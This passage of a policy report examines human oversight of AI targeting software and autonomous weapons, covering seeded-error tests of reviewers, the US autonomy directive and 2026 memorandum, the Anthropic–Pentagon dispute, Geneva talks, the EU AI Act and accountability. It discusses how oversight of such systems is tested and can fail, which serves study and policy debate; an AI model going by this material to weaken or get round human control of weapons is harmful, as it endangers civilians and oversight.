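### A test with seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that testers deliberately put into the software's output. Because they know the right answer, they can measure how often reviewers catch such mistakes, which is nearly impossible in real operations. A plan for the targeting cell might look like this.

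| Part of the test | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Footage | Recorded scenes in which testers have identified every vehicle | Gives a known answer |
| Wrong nominations | 1 in 20, mostly copied from the software's past mistakes | Keeps errors realistic and fairly rare |
| Right nominations | The other 19 in 20 | Shows how many real targets reviewers reject |
| Missed targets | Launchers that the software has not nominated | Tests the search for omissions |
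| Workload | 60 and 120 nominations an hour, early and late in a shift | Shows the effects of haste and fatigue |
| Comparison | The software alone, and reviewers without it | Shows whether combining them helps |

The exercise must include correct nominations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Testers should run it on a separate copy of the system. Inserting false targets into the live system would test reviewers at their normal level of alertness, but a single technical fault could send a false target to a firing unit.

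Suppose the army wants to show that fewer than 1 per cent of wrong nominations pass review. If the true rate is p, the chance that reviewers catch all of n seeded errors is

(1 − p)^n

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a cell misses less than 1 per cent of errors, a test needs at least 299 seeded errors, and the cell must catch them all. A cell that misses 1 per cent of errors has a 0.99^n chance of catching all n, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. With one seeded error in every 20 nominations and three minutes per review, each seeded error takes an hour of reviewers' time.

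| Share of wrong nominations passing review | Seeded errors needed if reviewers catch all | Needed if they miss one | Review time with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 14 | 22 | 14 hours |
| Under 10% | 29 | 46 | 29 hours |
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 | 59 hours |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 | 299 hours |

Few cells would pass the strictest test. The careful reviewer in the earlier example, who misses one wrong nomination in five, would miss about 60 of the 299. Even a cell that misses one in 200, half the rate the standard allows, would have a 22 per cent chance of catching all 299.

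At 60 nominations an hour, a cell of five could finish the test in only about 100 hours, but the result would be an average over everything in the test. If the army wants the same assurance for deserts, forests, villages and cities separately, it needs 299 errors in each. That would take the cell 400 hours, or ten working weeks in which it reviews no real targets. If each realistic case takes two hours to prepare, the seeded errors alone would take almost 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

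The average also covers all five reviewers. If they share the 299 errors equally and catch every one, each has caught about 60, which shows only that each reviewer's miss rate is probably under 5 per cent. Testing each person to the 1 per cent standard would take five times as much work.

A looser standard may be enough. If the software makes 50 wrong nominations in 1,000 and fewer than 10 per cent pass review, fewer than five wrong targets get through on average. The 1 per cent standard reduces this to fewer than one in every 2,000 nominations, but takes ten times as much testing. An army should decide whether that difference justifies the extra testing before it sees the results. The Ministry of Defence requires confidence in an AI component's performance to match the risk of failure, but leaves project teams to choose the figure.

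All these calculations assume the seeded errors are a fair sample of the ones reviewers will meet. If testers use obvious mistakes, such as a bus labelled as a rocket launcher, they would learn very little even from 299 catches out of 299. Basing the seeded errors on the software's past mistakes helps, but an enemy may invent decoys that cause new ones.

### What a software update does to the result

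A software update can make the test out of date. Suppose the old version often mistook lorries carrying pipes for launchers, and reviewers learned to look for pipes. If the new version recognises the pipes but mistakes mobile cranes for launchers, how well reviewers caught the old errors is a poor guide to how well they will catch the new ones. Developers revised Maven in 90-day cycles, so a ten-week test begun when one version was released would end about three weeks before the next.

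JSP 936 requires testers to check both old and new behaviour after an update, in case the software has lost an ability. The American directive likewise requires tests to confirm that changes to a weapon's software have not damaged critical safety features, and favours automated tools for this. A computer can rerun thousands of recorded scenes in a night, but this tests only the software, and people still have to review its new mistakes.

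Testers can reduce that work by running both versions on the same footage and comparing their nominations. They could then concentrate the seeded errors on the kinds of scene where the output has changed. If the reviewers caught all 59 new errors, testers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such errors pass review. The army could still rely on the older results for the other scenes, provided that the screen, the workload and the reviewers had not changed.

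The review becomes harder to test as the software becomes more accurate. If the new version makes one wrong nomination in 100 instead of one in 20, a realistic test takes five hours of review for each seeded error, so the 299-error test takes almost 1,500 hours. Seeding errors more often would shorten the test but make it less realistic.

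## What do the rules require, and who answers when supervision fails?

An army that tests its reviewers by planting errors for them to catch still has to decide what score is good enough. The main rules on autonomous weapons call for human judgment or control but don't set a standard for how well people must perform it. They also leave it unclear who is responsible when a supervised machine kills the wrong people.

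### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is more concrete about the interface, which must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they must take and which the system will take. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. A Patriot display built to this standard might have warned the tactical director in 2003 that readying a launcher in automatic mode would fire it.

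Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three before fielding. Before fielding, the officials check that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate judgment. A weapon could pass this check by allowing operators to exercise judgment, even if nobody has measured how well they do so.

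| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, equipment targets only | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles, equipment targets only | No |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Other autonomous weapons | Yes, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for urgent military need |

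A missile-defence battery like Patriot would normally be exempt because it defends bases, although it would still need ordinary testing and a legal review. The exemption makes sense because crews have so little time to react, but it covers the kind of weapon that shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

The semi-autonomous category includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. Human control then depends on how the crew uses the missile, because the missile may be unable to distinguish a selected target from a similar one.

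The directive does not require a person in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "human judgment" means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control. A defence official nevertheless told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". This may describe how the armed forces operate in practice.

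Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, defends the word as deliberately flexible because the right level varies between weapons and situations. A single level would be hard to write for both a missile battery and a targeting cell. But the strictness of a flexible standard depends on the officials who apply it, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

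### Has the Pentagon rewritten the directive?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to complete an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and required a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so it isn't clear what has changed, if anything. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, but this does not oblige it to publish the text. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

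The memorandum gives some idea of what the White House wants. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and does not mention the directive's standard of human judgment. But it also requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This requirement would cover advisory targeting software, which the directive does not. It is a weak safeguard for a strike because corrective action could come after the missile has landed.

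Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into harming civilians so that the host country would expel American forces. He asked how the new directive would guard against mistaken recommendations from decision-support systems as well as mistakes by weapons.

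Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first in the weapons they deploy. Patriot's history is a reason for caution, because the US Army had strong incentives to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft and still fielded a system that did so. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz considers generals who trust their dashboards too much a greater danger than killer drones. The 2023 directive would not address that danger because it applies to weapon systems, which do not include dashboards.

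Congress may make the rules more detailed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require a way for operators to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The bill would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which would help estimate how often crews misidentify aircraft.

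The draft still does not define "appropriate" judgment, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate committee would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### Can an AI company limit how an army uses its models?

The Pentagon has also argued with AI companies over who sets the limits. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers let the department use their models for "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February and, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk.

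The memorandum signed in June goes further, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the agencies depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

The government has a good case against letting a supplier switch off a system during a battle. CSIS argues that software this important should belong to the armed forces, partly to protect it from decisions by chief executives. Banning unapproved changes also helps safety, because an update can invalidate the tests that a weapon or its operators have passed.

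Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. That conclusion is too strong, because a government could refuse to let a company set limits and still set strict ones itself. But American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them.

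The phrase also fits poorly with the Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive repeats. Those principles require each AI capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to undergo testing for those uses. A model that drafts reports well may be useless for telling soldiers from farmers, and its developer may know this before the army does. An army could reconcile the two policies by buying a model for any lawful use but letting units use it only for tasks on which the army has tested it.

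NOTUS reports that Claude helped orchestrate attacks on the first day of the Iran war. That use attracted the most attention during the war, but the dispute concerned a different one. The company's limit on fully autonomous weapons would not by itself rule out helping people find and choose targets.

### The talks in Geneva

International talks take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

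A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting possible elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, the group's draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for a ban on states making or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures.

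The phrase "context-appropriate" hid a disagreement about when people must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces the questions that the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put to governments. He asked whether people must always control a weapon directly while it selects and engages a target, or can sometimes control it indirectly, before it starts searching.

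The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting held the following week, records in den Bosch's summary of the agreed elements. They require control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and specify how people should exercise both. People must also be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. Other elements cover responsibility, accountability and reducing risks throughout a weapon's life.

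Governments read the text differently. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. Russia told the later meeting that human control was important, but that each state should decide its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The agreement is therefore narrower than the shared wording suggests. A state could give its operators a veto but no time to use it, and still claim to have kept human control in a form suited to the context.

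On 21 November, the treaty's members gave the group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members did not commit to binding rules. They will decide after the drafting whether to make the instrument a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news site Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one.

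Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair. The states had not agreed on so much wording before, but the decision does not require any army to change a display, staff another post or give a reviewer more time.

### Stricter rules for civilian software

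The European Union's AI Act (2024) is more specific about human oversight, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 covers "high-risk" civilian systems, including some used in policing, hiring and education. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which neither Directive 3000.09 nor in den Bosch's summary mentions.

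Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately, although the law allows some exceptions for police and border control. Article 14 would not require anyone to check a match if an army used similar software to nominate a person for an air strike.

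Legislators left military systems out of the AI Act partly because international law already governs armed conflict. That law is stricter in some ways, since it limits whom an army may attack, but it doesn't specify what engineers must put on a screen. Armies could adopt Article 14's requirements as policy without waiting for a treaty, except perhaps the double check when there are only seconds to act.

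Copying Article 14 would not solve the whole problem. People who are aware of automation bias may still follow bad advice, since even practice with a machine's failures did not eliminate complacency in the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. Green also objects that oversight rules assume people can do a job nobody has tested them on, and much of that objection applies to Article 14 because it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

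### When is control meaningful?

Many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners and scholars developed to exclude control that is only nominal. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states endorsed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025. British defence doctrine also uses it, but says that "context-appropriate human involvement" can achieve such control, which brings back the same uncertainty.

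Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted it from a philosophical theory about when people are responsible for their own actions. On their account, control is meaningful if it meets two conditions:

- *Tracking.* The whole system, including its people and procedures, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If a target becomes a school, the system stops treating it as a target.
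- *Tracing.* At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition depends on who fires the weapon. A battery that fires automatically over an empty sea could satisfy both, and a reviewer's approval of a strike may not be enough to satisfy either if it is based on a cropped picture. The next table applies the two conditions to three earlier cases.

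| Case | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | Failed. The criteria did not separate a missile from a friendly jet coming in to land | Doubtful. The crew did not know how broad the criteria were |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | Failed, if the operators cared about civilians. The drone could not respond to people near its path | Unclear. Someone chose the petrol station, but may not have known how well the drone avoided buildings |
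| School at Minab | Failed. The target record did not change when the building became a school | Partly met. Planners could understand the risk of old data, but responsibility was spread across several offices |

The account explains why a person in the loop may not be enough, but it sets no standard for how well a system must respond to reasons or how much the responsible person must understand. Testers could measure both. They could take 100 nominations that a cell would be right to approve and change one fact in each to make the strike unlawful, such as a family moving into the building. If the cell still approved 30 of the altered nominations, it would have failed to track an important reason 30 per cent of the time. For tracing, they could ask the commander to predict what the software would do in unfamiliar scenes and compare the predictions with the results.

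It also matters whose reasons guide the weapon. If a weapon does exactly what a commander wants, and the commander wants to kill civilians, the weapon is under control in an ordinary sense, but its use is still a crime. Control therefore cannot replace the rules on whom an army may attack.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability requires meaningful human control. In practice, an organisation can always find someone to blame, even if that person had little control.

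In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there misunderstood what was happening, partly because a control panel light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. Much of the early blame still fell on them.

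The reprimand recommended for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 fits her argument. The director gave the fatal order, but other people had chosen the automatic mode, the standby procedure and the training. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". Including the chain of command matters because an operator's approval is the easiest decision for investigators to find.

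Operators can still deserve blame. If nobody held them responsible, they would have less reason to watch the footage or question a label. A fair inquiry would compare what each person did with what they could have known and changed.

| Person | What they control | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Software errors and warnings about its limits | Leaves out poor test results under trees |
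| Official who approves fielding | Testing, staffing and training | Accepts tests that had no users |
| Keeper of target records | Accuracy and age of the data | Ignores a note that a base is now a school |
| Commander | Thresholds, pace and limits on attacks | Orders 118 reviews in two hours |
| Operator | The decision on one target | Approves without opening available footage |

Criminal law covers only some of these failures. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime if it is intentional, which usually excludes honest mistakes. Commanders can also be liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so this doctrine does not apply easily when nobody intended the harm. The state remains responsible for unlawful acts by its forces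 and may owe compensation, but paying it does not by itself identify which office made the mistake.

Military discipline and public inquiries could cover more of the table, but they would need records of who set the threshold and who approved the test, as well as who clicked "approve". The Senate's proposed records of target selection would help only with the last of these decisions.

### Approve each target, set limits or prohibit?

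People who want a human decision on every target argue that only someone looking at the current scene can judge whether an attack is lawful, because a soldier may be surrendering or a family may have just walked into the building. Requiring a decision also slows the attack down and leaves someone who can explain it. The best reply is that approval may add little when the reviewer has no time or independent evidence, and that requiring it can lead to deaths when ten missiles arrive together. It may also create the crumple zone that Elish describes. This reply is convincing for missile defence but much weaker for buildings and other fixed targets, where commanders often create the time pressure themselves and could give reviewers longer.

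The American approach allows people to control a weapon by limiting its targets, area and duration beforehand. Its supporters say that commanders can think more carefully before an attack than an operator can during one. They can also point out that armies already fire artillery without approving each person it might hit. The American government said in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and harm fewer civilians.

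Critics reply that a commander who sets limits is approving attacks on people and objects that nobody has yet seen. An artillery shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, but where a searching drone strikes depends on what it finds. Tight limits answer much of this objection when the area is empty and the time short, but not in a city, where the facts can change within minutes and the software may not recognise the change. The claim about accuracy would also need evidence from similar places, because a weapon can choose the wrong object and still hit it precisely.

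Those who favour prohibition often want it for only some weapons. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and for limits on the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also supports combining prohibitions with regulations. A ban on machines that search for people to kill would be clearer than a duty to use "appropriate" judgment. It would also rule out the kind of attack Kokhanovskyy described near Bakhmut, while still allowing missile defences. Supporters also object on moral grounds to letting a machine decide that a person should die, an objection that would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

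The main difficulty with a ban is enforcement. A drone that finishes an attack on a target chosen by its operator may look identical to one that searches for its own target, and a software update could turn one into the other. Countries that obeyed a ban could face enemies that did not, and the military powers most likely to build these weapons have resisted binding rules. This is a strong argument against relying on a ban alone, but not against having one. The same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without an inspection system. Those lasers were less useful to armies than autonomous drones are, so the precedent doesn't show that a ban would hold in a major war. A ban would still give investigators a clear rule to apply if they recovered a drone's code, as Ukrainian experts say they did in Zaporizhzhia.
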